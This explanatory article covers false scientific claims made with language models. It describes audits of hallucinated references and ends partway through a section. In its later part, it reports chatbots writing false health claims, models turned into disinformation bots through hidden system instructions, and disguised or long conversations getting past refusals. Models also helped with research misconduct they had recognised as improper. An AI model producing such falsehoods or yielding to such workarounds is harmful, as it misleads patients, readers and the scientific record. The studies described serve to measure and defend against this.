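# False scientific claims made with AI, and the tools that check them

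## What is a false scientific claim made with AI, and what does checking it involve?

A large language model is a program that writes text by imitating patterns in a very large body of existing text. Scientists use such models to polish their English, search the literature, analyse data and draft papers. The models also produce references to papers that do not exist, results that nobody measured, and arguments whose steps do not connect. Usually nobody asked for these falsehoods. Researchers call them hallucinations, meaning false content that a language model produces as if it were true. People can also deliberately have a model write up a conclusion they know to be wrong.

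False content is misinformation when the people who spread it do not mean to deceive, and disinformation when they do. The evidence for the two is very unequal. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that about 147,000 hallucinated citations entered four large collections of papers in 2025, but this count does not show whether the people who included them meant to deceive.

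Three questions follow. Is the deliberate use of language models to produce false science a realistic threat? How well do checking tools (software that tests a scientific text for invented references, unsupported claims or errors) catch false or manipulated reports? And does releasing such a tool also help people who write false claims? Tools and datasets that can be used for both protection and harm are called dual-use, a term borrowed from the debate over weapons technology.

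### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers adjust the model until its probabilities fit a huge collection of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this collection contains examples of fluent language but no labels marking statements as true or false. Training on more scientific text does not fix this. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Galactica, a model trained on some 48 million scientific papers and other reference texts. It wrote authoritative-sounding falsehoods with fabricated references, and its public demonstration closed shortly after release.

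Some errors are far more likely than others. Models rarely misspell a word, because spelling follows patterns that recur everywhere. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, made this precise by comparing writing with an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. Any model can serve as such a judge: accept a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and reject it otherwise. Try the judge on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and the following holds:

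rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misjudged statements − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model's output lands above that probability threshold and how often the training text does. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. The middle term is also small for facts like birthdays, where each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones will write wrong ones, even if its training text contained no errors. For facts with no pattern, the minimum error rate is roughly the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of them wrong.

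The format of a reference is rigid and therefore easy to imitate, as *GhostCite* (2026) notes, but the combination of authors, title and year is arbitrary and hard to get right. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title and year, all wrong but believable. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same problem in made-up bibliographies, which combine surnames from the right field into teams that never wrote together and pair respected journals with titles they never printed.

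Developers then train the model further, which reduces hallucination but has not ended it. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining hallucination to the way the field scores models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly and declined 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly and declined 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, it scores −51 and the newer model scores −4. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating the penalty for errors inside each question,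 so that a model can earn a good score by declining.

Researchers disagree about whether hallucination can be eliminated completely. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) pairs this account with a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program which looks up a fixed list of facts, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. That is true, but such a program would be little help in drafting a paper. In practice, hallucination rates have fallen a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. The most accurate model on the list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, answers only 68% of the questions correctly.

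### Four kinds of author

The same invented reference can reach a journal from very different people.

Even an honest author can miss a hallucination. An AI tool silently added a fake source to a paper by Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, according to Feedbagel (2026), which summarises an article in Fortune. The journal caught it before publication. Other authors are careless and don't check. In May 2026 an ethics journal retracted a paper on biased algorithms in medicine after finding that its sole author, a high school student, had used AI to identify sources and never verified them, Retraction Watch reported. Honest mistakes and carelessness can be hard to tell apart. In Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article*, an author says he had asked ChatGPT to make sure his references contained no mistakes, and blames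 that check for the problem.

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated or formulaic papers, or authorship on them. For example, a doctor who needs publications for a promotion might buy first authorship of a study of a gene in lung cancer. An AI model wrote the text, and nobody ran the experiment. The mill needs the paper to pass review and then attract no attention, and it doesn't much care whether anyone believes the result.

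A campaigner who makes a false scientific claim wants people to notice and believe it. Suppose a pressure group wants a harmless food additive taken off the market, so it has an AI model write up a trial, with invented patients, that links the additive to liver damage. The group may not need a journal, because it could post the report as a preprint (a paper made public before peer review) and send the link to reporters.

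American rules on research misconduct make a similar distinction. *Research misconduct* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error. Carelessness can count as misconduct if it is reckless, which the rules define, in the wording quoted by Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings*, as "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism." An author who knows that chatbots invent references and pastes them in unread might well meet that definition. Under the text published by the Office of Research Integrity (2025), a university's initial inquiry must record any evidence of honest error but may not yet decide whether the researcher acted with intent.

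A checking tool has less evidence than a university because it has only the paper. The number of faults can hint at whether they were deliberate. Topaz searched the biomedical literature for invented references, and in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) he says that 91% of the papers his group flagged had only one or two, many of them "likely honest mistakes". In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were invented. But a low count does not rule out fraud, because a paper mill with decent software could attach a faultless reference list to invented data.

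Someone can also make a false claim deliberately by refining it, which means having a model revise it repeatedly until it reads as sound. A few requests for clearer, more confident prose could turn the made-up sentence "Among 40 volunteers, those who took the supplement reported somewhat less fatigue" into "The supplement reduces fatigue," even though the evidence has not changed. King warns that smoother prose in automatic scientific writing can turn uncertainty into certainty, or association into causation. An honest author can do this without noticing, and someone who wants to promote a conclusion can do it on purpose. The model's training may make the deliberate version easier. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* notes that human raters, whose judgments shape that training, tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

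### Where a claim can be false

The most superficial fault is an invented reference, a citation to a work that does not exist. Finding one takes an existence check, which means looking up the title, authors and year in bibliographic databases. A simple script may not be enough. Chris Graf, who directs research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, told Retraction Watch that the problem is "more complex than it may at first appear".

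Many invented references are partly real. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, by Naddaf and Quill, describes how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who hunts fabricated papers, learned that a dental journal had cited him for a work he did not recognise. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of research on computing education, found 30 hallucinated references. Thirteen matched no existing work, and 17 attached false authors, venues or years to a real title. Many other references that first looked suspicious turned out to be real works with mismatched records in a publisher's database, or ordinary human errors. Some fabrications are cruder. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which sorts 100 fabricated citations from a leading machine-learning conference, has a category for leftover placeholders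 such as an author called "Firstname Lastname".

A citation can also point to a real paper that does not say what the author claims. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) places this at the top of its severity scale for citations, because every detail of the entry is correct and a database lookup finds nothing wrong. For example, an author might cite a study in mice as proof of an effect in patients. Catching this requires claim verification, which means deciding whether given evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. A person or program has to obtain the cited paper, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. The abstract is often not enough, as King points out, because it compresses the authors' preferred conclusion and tends to leave out the limitations. AI did not create this problem. *GhostCite* cites an older estimate that a substantial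 fraction of citations are copied from other papers' reference lists by authors who never consulted the original.

A paper can also cite its sources faithfully and still reason badly. Its percentages may not match its counts, its statistical test may not suit its data, or its conclusion may not follow. To check a paper internally, a reader recalculates the numbers, reruns the code and follows the argument step by step. Researchers test software on this task by planting errors in papers. *FLAWS* (2025), for example, inserts errors that undermine a paper's central claims. Mathematicians can use a stricter check, the machine-checked proof. They write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks it line by line. A proof that passes shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises describe the world.

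The most serious fault is that nobody collected the data. Such a paper can have real references, accurate summaries of them and correct arithmetic, and so pass all the checks above. Odd patterns in the numbers may raise suspicion, but confirmation generally requires evidence from outside the paper, such as instrument files, laboratory notebooks, patient records or an attempt to repeat the experiment. American misconduct rules reflect this by requiring a university to take custody of the research records, whenever possible, before or when it notifies the researcher under suspicion, according to the Office of Research Integrity.

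King wants every factual statement in a machine-written paper to be traceable to a publication, a dataset, a recorded experiment, an analysis that others can run, or a formally verified deduction. This would help honest and careless authors a great deal. A determined deceiver could still fabricate the dataset too, though that would take more work.

### How to measure a checking tool

Suppose a journal runs a tool on 1,000 references, of which 20 are invented. The counts are made up.

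| | Tool flags it | Tool passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real reference | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the tool finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of sound references that it wrongly flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is only 18 of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three out of four warnings are about sound references.

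The cause is the base rate, the share of checked items that are faulty, which is only 2% here. If the same tool checked 1,000 references of which 200 were invented, it would flag 180 of those and 40 real ones, for a precision of 82%. A tool can therefore do well on a test set where half the items are faulty but have much lower precision when an editor uses it. In the biomedical papers that Zhao and colleagues sampled, hallucinated citations made up an estimated 0.27% of references by August 2025. At that base rate, fewer than one in twenty of this hypothetical tool's warnings would be right.

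The harm false alarms do depends on what happens after a warning. If an editor only asks the author for a link, 49 false alarms waste some time and a little goodwill. But some computing education venues now list fabricated references as grounds for rejecting a paper without review, according to *Testing Our Foundations*. At those venues, a false alarm that nobody double-checks could get an honest paper rejected.

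## How many invented references has AI put into the scientific record?

Researchers have measured invented references better than any other kind of falsehood that language models write into papers. A program can check whether millions of references exist, but judging whether a sentence about a drug trial is false takes someone who knows the field. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that counting invented references was "low-hanging fruit", and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem.

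A reference that a program cannot find may still be real. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an automatic check of 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI, which found no match for 939. In 78.5% of those cases, the software had probably garbled a real reference while extracting the text, and another 16.4% had a dead link. The remaining 5.1%, about 48 references, resembled no known work. References to nonexistent works also existed before language models. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Tay blames typos, careless copying and citing without reading.

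A count of AI-invented references has to exclude this background. Two large studies from May 2026 did this in different ways and produced very different totals.

### Estimating the excess

Some references matched no known work even before language models came into common use. Zhao and colleagues measured that earlier rate and treated the later rise as hallucination. They did not try to identify individual fakes.

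The researchers gathered 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025. They used papers from three preprint servers, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law). They also used a random tenth of the papers in PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal papers. Their program looked up each reference's title in an index built from two open databases and accepted near matches, such as titles that differed by up to three characters. This matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed news articles and other non-academic sources and corrected badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched.

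The program searched Google Scholar for these references. It accepted a reference if the work itself turned up there, or if at least three records cited the same title. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum because Google Scholar creates entries from papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can end up with its own entry.

Some references had no match even in papers from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. The share of unmatched references stayed roughly level until late 2022 and then climbed. To estimate how many references were hallucinated in each later month, the researchers calculated how far the share had risen since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and adjusted for changes in which journals the papers cited. They then multiplied the excess by the number of references that month. As a hypothetical example, if the share was 0.2% in November 2022 and is 0.5% now, the excess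 is 0.3 percentage points, so a month with a million references contains about 3,000 hallucinated ones. Three in five unmatched references would then be hallucinated, but the researchers can't use this method to identify which ones.

For August 2025, the last month of data, the estimates were as follows.

| Collection | Hallucinated share of references | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
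| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The count for PubMed Central is evidently for the whole collection, not just the sampled tenth. It makes up nearly two thirds of the month's total, so most of these references are in peer-reviewed journal papers. The researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly counts and extended it to December to reach their 2025 total of 146,932, so the last four months of that total are a projection.

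An excess of unmatched references could have other causes. For example, databases take time to list new works, so papers that cite very recent literature might have more unmatched references. The best evidence against this is a manual check in which students searched, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each collection from the third quarter of 2025. In all four collections, the share that did not exist matched the method's prediction, within sampling error. The excess was also larger in arXiv subfields whose abstracts contained more AI-written text, according to detection software (a correlation of 0.44).

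The estimate is probably too low. The program compared only titles, so a real title with false authors counted as a match. It also skipped the 18% of references that had no title.

The hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. PubMed Central shows the same pattern. SSRN is a partial exception, because the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by 2 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a few very bad papers cannot explain the total. They think it more likely that models suggest a mix of real and invented works and that authors adopt some of these suggestions without checking them all.

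Less experienced authors are more likely to cite hallucinated references. On arXiv, last authors on papers with such references, who in many fields lead the research group, had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. By 2025 it had largely closed because these authors had begun publishing faster. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of hallucinated references. Real researchers named in hallucinated references tend to be prominent, with 69% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

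### Confirming cases one by one

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) looked for individual cases instead. Their Lancet letter, *Fabricated citations*, covers nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open-access collection, from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, they kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the main index of biomedical papers. Their program compared each reference with the record at that number. Where the two differed, filters and a small language model set aside formatting slips and shortened titles. The program then searched four databases for the remaining mismatches and counted a reference as fabricated only if it found the work in none of them.

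In total, 4,046 references in 2,810 papers were flagged as invented. (Retraction Watch's article gives 4,406, apparently a misprint.) Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and estimated that 91% of the flagged references were indeed invented, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 were not. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277.

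The letter also gives the number of invented references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. The 2026 figure is higher than the number of papers affected (one in 277, or about 36 per 10,000) because some papers contain several invented references.

The two studies appear to conflict. The estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, 8,140 invented references, is twice the number Topaz and colleagues confirmed in more than three years. Much of their period came before the surge, but that explains only part of the difference. In the last quarter of 2025 they found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. The collection grew by an average of about 66,000 papers a month, so their rate implies roughly 340 invented references a month. The August estimate is about 24 times that.

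Most of the difference probably arises because the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A work that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article suspects that publishers' matching software often attaches these wrong identifiers. If so, whether the audit caught an invented reference often depended on whether the software had mismatched it. Topaz and colleagues left out the 23% of references that had no identifier, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not index. That 23% would also include any invented journal articles that had none.

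Their later steps could also miss invented references. If Google Scholar had already copied an invented reference from the paper that cited it, a search there might make the reference look real. They measured precision but not the detection rate, so nobody knows how many invented references the program missed.

A smaller investigation suggests that the higher estimate is nearer the truth. Naddaf and Quill report that Nature's news team and the company Grounded AI took a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, from five large publishers. Software ranked them by how suspicious their references looked, and the reporters checked the top 100 by hand. In 65 of these, at least one reference pointed to a work that did not seem to exist. That is 1.6% of the sample, about seven times the rate of one in 458 in the Lancet letter. The true rate could be higher, because the reporters did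 not check the few hundred other publications that the software flagged as risky. If 1.6% held for the year's 7 million or so scholarly publications, more than 110,000 would contain an invalid reference.

The Nature sample covers all subjects and the Lancet audit covers only biomedicine, so they are not exactly comparable. But the Nature sample did not depend on PubMed identifiers, and its result fits better with the study by Zhao and colleagues, who estimate that the share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection.

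An excess estimate is a better guide to the size of the problem than a list of confirmed cases, which only sets a minimum for the total. But an editor could not retract a paper because of an excess estimate, while a confirmed case gives the editor a reason to write to the author.

In both studies, the steep rise begins in mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the Lancet letter attributes the delay to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, and also mentions paper mills and changes in what journals index as possible contributors. Publication time cannot fully explain the delay, because the same delay appears on preprint servers, which post papers within days. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the cause may be newer AI research assistants, which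 search the web and write the citations themselves.

### Conference papers

Several groups have audited computer science conferences, whose authors took up language models early. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one reference it could not match, and they confirmed by hand that 295 of these, or one in ten, contained an invented reference. About 5% of the papers with only one flagged reference contained an invented one, as did all ten papers with nine or more. The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. These counts are minimums, because the software checked only references that mentioned these conferences or arXiv.

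The ratio of suspected to confirmed cases was similar in research on computing education. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 30 invented references out of 464 suspects. At the field's main American conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Two audits of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, produced very different results. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reported on a scan of more than 4,000 of the papers by GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software. GPTZero's staff reviewed every citation the software flagged, and the published list has 100 invented citations in 53 papers. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, ran their own program, RefChecker, on papers from NeurIPS and several other conferences.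 They found that about one NeurIPS paper in twenty had at least two references that were probably hallucinated.

RefChecker counts a reference as invented if the work does not exist or if the work is real but its author list is largely wrong. It ignores wrong years and venues. GPTZero also flags false authors, so the definitions do not obviously explain such a wide gap. The gap may come from how they handle doubtful cases. GPTZero had people confirm each one, while RefChecker uses a web search for references it cannot resolve.

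| Audit | Papers from 2025 | Papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers | 0.2% |
| GPTZero, reported by Goldman | NeurIPS | 1.1% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects | 1.6% |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP | 2.6% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security (computer security) | About 5%, with two or more each |

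### Authors who do not exist

Language models invent people as well as papers, and they reuse the same names. Brzozowski and Chung (*The Ghost Couple*, 2026) asked models from three companies to make up experts. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, named its expert Elena Vasquez about two thirds of the time. When asked for two experts, it often paired her with Marcus Chen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. Anthropic's newer models use Vasquez much less.

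The researchers then looked for these names in scholarly databases. Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Maiberg (2026) notes in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account there can get a DOI, a permanent identifier for a document. A search for two nonexistent journals returned 1,655 records. The records carried publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but the registration server had logged 99% of them in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez was the most frequently listed author, with 77 records. Real people have that name, but Brzozowski and Chung found none who worked in the stated field at the stated institution.

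These records are whole papers, not references, so they do not belong in the totals above. But each has a genuine DOI, so a citation to one could pass an existence check, which makes invented references harder to count.

### Carelessness or deceit?

The Zenodo records are also better evidence of intent than anything in the large audits. An author can paste in a false reference without noticing, but backdating more than a thousand papers in nonexistent journals must have been deliberate. The purpose is harder to infer, because the records would look much the same whether someone wanted to pad publication lists, plant citations or test an automated system.

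The counts of invented references don't show what caused them. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists this among the limits of the Lancet audit, which could not distinguish paper mills and intentional misconduct from uncritical use of AI. The invented references are spread thinly across papers, which suggests carelessness, as Topaz said of his own findings. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports the same pattern at NeurIPS, where 92% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references.

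Some authors may not have used a language model. Sakai and colleagues warn that false entries can come from Google Scholar or reference-management software, so they oppose automatic penalties. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* reports that one of the invented NeurIPS references had already appeared in the first version of another group's preprint. It suggests that a model may have learned the reference from there, but an author could just as well have copied it by hand.

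Some clusters of invented references appear to come from commercial operations. CIDRAP reports that the Lancet audit found 11 papers with the same two core authors in one surgical journal in 2025. Together, the papers contained 15 invented references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut microbes. Topaz told Retraction Watch that invented references are concentrated in large open-access journals, where others have seen paper mills cluster. Naddaf and Quill say it is unclear how much fabricated papers contribute to the total.

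These figures are an even poorer measure of deliberate attempts to mislead the public, since a careful deceiver would cite real papers and so would not be counted.

### Is the rest of the paper sound?

When GPTZero published its list, the NeurIPS board replied that the content of the affected papers was "not necessarily invalidated", Goldman reported. Some of the false citations may have come from authors who gave a language model a partial description of a real paper and asked for a formatted reference, which certainly happens. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classes 27 of the 100 citations as mixtures of real and false details, which this kind of error would produce. Another 66 correspond to no real work, so this explanation doesn't fit them.

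The board's general point still holds, as the dental paper that cited Guillaume Cabanac for a work he did not recognise shows. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the reference came from a ChatGPT suggestion and did not affect the conclusions, and the journal corrected it. Russinovich and colleagues also found probable hallucinations in papers that had won awards. But Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that invented references more often accompany broader problems in a paper's content.

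Some statistical evidence supports Graf's view. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucinated references were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted. But this evidence is partly circular, since arXiv's screening software checks for unusual bibliographies, among other things. A better test would compare the data and reasoning in papers with and without invented references, matched by field and date. The audits described here counted references and did not attempt this.

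How much an invented reference matters also depends on its role in the paper. Retraction Watch reports that Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want journals to retract every paper that has one. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, thinks retraction should depend on how far the reference supports the results. If an experimental paper cites a nonexistent study in its introduction, its measurements may still be sound. In a review article, the cited studies are the data, and Resnik and Hosseini argue that inventing one amounts to fabricating data. The Lancet audit also found that invented references were more common in review articles, with 16.7 per 10,000 articles, compared with 10.6 per 10,000 papers of other kinds.

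## Can language models write convincing false science on request?

Most of the invented references in the audits probably came from authors who had not asked for them. But a person who wants a model to write false science has to ask for it, and the model can refuse. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often models refuse, first with requests for false health claims and more recently with requests for help with research misconduct.

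### Health claims

A group based largely in Adelaide, Australia, has run a series of these tests. For *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) sent 40 direct requests to each of five chatbots in September 2023, asking for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer. ChatGPT wrote all 40 posts, Google's Bard wrote 37, and HuggingChat, which ran Meta's Llama 2, wrote 36. These 113 posts came to more than 40,000 words, and Bard wrote its 37 in 23 minutes. Across this round and a smaller one 12 weeks later, the study reports that these three chatbots refused 7 of 150 requests, or 5%.

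Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude 2 refused all 80 of Menz and colleagues' direct requests, and 160 more worded to get around safeguards. Copilot ran on GPT-4, the same model as ChatGPT, so Microsoft had probably added filters of its own. Twelve weeks later, however, Copilot wrote the posts when asked directly, and the researchers could not tell whether Microsoft had intended the change. They reported the false posts to the developers of the three chatbots that had complied, but none of the developers replied.

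The group's next study looked at a less visible kind of misuse, in which the people asking the questions are honest and only the person who set up the chatbot means to deceive. Companies can build a model into their products through an application programming interface (API) and give it standing instructions that users never see. Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, used such instructions to turn five models into chatbots that answer health questions falsely. They asked each chatbot ten questions twice, including whether vaccines are safe and how HIV spreads. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave false answers all 20 times, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times.

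In late November 2025 the group tested consumer chatbots again, sending each of six chatbots 30 direct requests and 60 indirect ones about six false claims (Modi, Alex and colleagues, 2026, *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*).

| Chatbot (model) | False texts from 30 direct requests | False texts from 60 indirect requests |
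|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 |
| Claude (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (Gemini 3.0 Pro) | 0 | 58 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 46 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 35 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 52 |

ChatGPT had improved from full compliance to full refusal in two years. A test with only direct requests would have ranked Gemini level with Claude, so such scores depend on which kinds of requests are tested. The perfect scores should also be read with some caution. The researchers reused published requests from their 2023 study, so developers could have trained their models to refuse those particular ones. A model that refuses in a chat window may also behave differently through an API. The earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave false answers through an API, and the 2026 study did not repeat that test.

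None of these tests covers the newest models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released by December 2026. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (an October 2026 simulation) comes closer. It asked ten models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 times and Claude Opus 5 three times. The other eight models, including GPT-5.5, never refused. These claims were not clearly scientific, and a developer who has trained a model to be careful about vaccines may not have done the same for other subjects. The low numbers therefore don't show that the Claude models have become worse at refusing medical falsehoods, but they suggest that refusal depends heavily on the topic.

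### What makes the text look scientific

The false answers in the 2025 study resembled real medical writing. Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) lists percentages, scientific jargon and fabricated references that named real, leading journals. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information* adds logical-sounding accounts of cause and effect. The 2023 blog posts also quoted invented doctors and patients.

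An exact percentage implies that somebody measured something. A causal story (a chemical enters the skin, damages cells, and years later a tumour grows) lets readers feel they have followed the evidence even though the story provides none. A reference to a famous journal implies that experts have already checked the claim. All of this is easy to imitate, for the same reasons that references are easy to invent, and readers have to check other sources to find out that the claim has no support.

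References are the weakest part of the false science that language models write. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 50 test cases on each of seven models from early 2025. In each case, they asked the model to support one of 14 misleading medical statements, each from a different specialty. They also asked for two references and told the model to make sure these were authentic. Depending on the model, between 39% and 73% of the references were hallucinated. Checking whether the references existed would have exposed many of these texts.

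Polished prose also used to be some evidence of quality, since it took education and effort to produce. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), who analysed papers from three large preprint repositories, report that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of scientific quality. Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, predicts that readers will believe the same falsehood more readily in clinical language than in everyday language, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test.

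### Help with research misconduct

*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests whether models will help a researcher cheat, for example by writing a results table for an experiment that never finished. Each of its 270 scenarios has four improper requests, ranging from blatant to well disguised, and one honest request about the same situation. The team sent all 1,350 requests to 16 models released between 2024 and 2026. On average, the models refused 79% of the most blatant requests and 28% of the best disguised. Newer models generally refused more often, but disguise still worked on them. An AI model graded the answers, and its grades agreed closely with those of three people who graded a sample of 1,000.

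Disguise explains only part of that fall from 79%. Models are also much readier to advise against misconduct than to refuse to take part in it. Many of the most blatant requests asked whether an action would be acceptable. The next group described the same misconduct almost as openly but told the model to carry it out, and refusals fell to 56%. In a follow-up with eight models, *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) turned 32 instructions into questions about whether the action was acceptable, and refusals rose from 52% to 88%.

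The benchmark also varied the user's intent. Models refused 91% of the most blatant requests when the user did not understand the rules, 76% when the user was deliberately cheating, and 72% when the user was cutting a corner under pressure. They most often refused the users who meant no harm, possibly because a confused user is more likely to ask for permission first.

The models often helped with requests they seemed to recognise as improper. Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them, in separate conversations, whether fulfilling each request would involve misconduct. The models answered yes for 91% of the best disguised requests but refused only 33% when told to do the work. However, they also classified about a quarter of the honest requests as misconduct, so some of that 91% reflects a general tendency to answer yes. The gap between recognising misconduct and refusing to help varied greatly by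 model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 6% of the improper requests it had recognised, and the older GPT-4o helped with 73%.

Models become less likely to refuse as a conversation continues. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* (2026) describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv. Their requests ranged from innocent curiosity about physics to submitting junk papers under a rival's name. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request at first, but every model eventually helped with at least some requests when the conversation continued. The bar for helping was low, since giving useful information counted as well as writing a complete fake paper. Claude models resisted best, though Alemi works for Anthropic, which makes them. Anthropic ran a similar test that counted only content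 someone could use fraudulently. Claude Opus 4.6 produced such content in about 1% of cases, and Grok-3 did in more than 30%.

These tests measure willingness more than skill. SciIntBench, for example, limited most answers to 400 tokens, which is a few paragraphs.

### Would it fool an expert?

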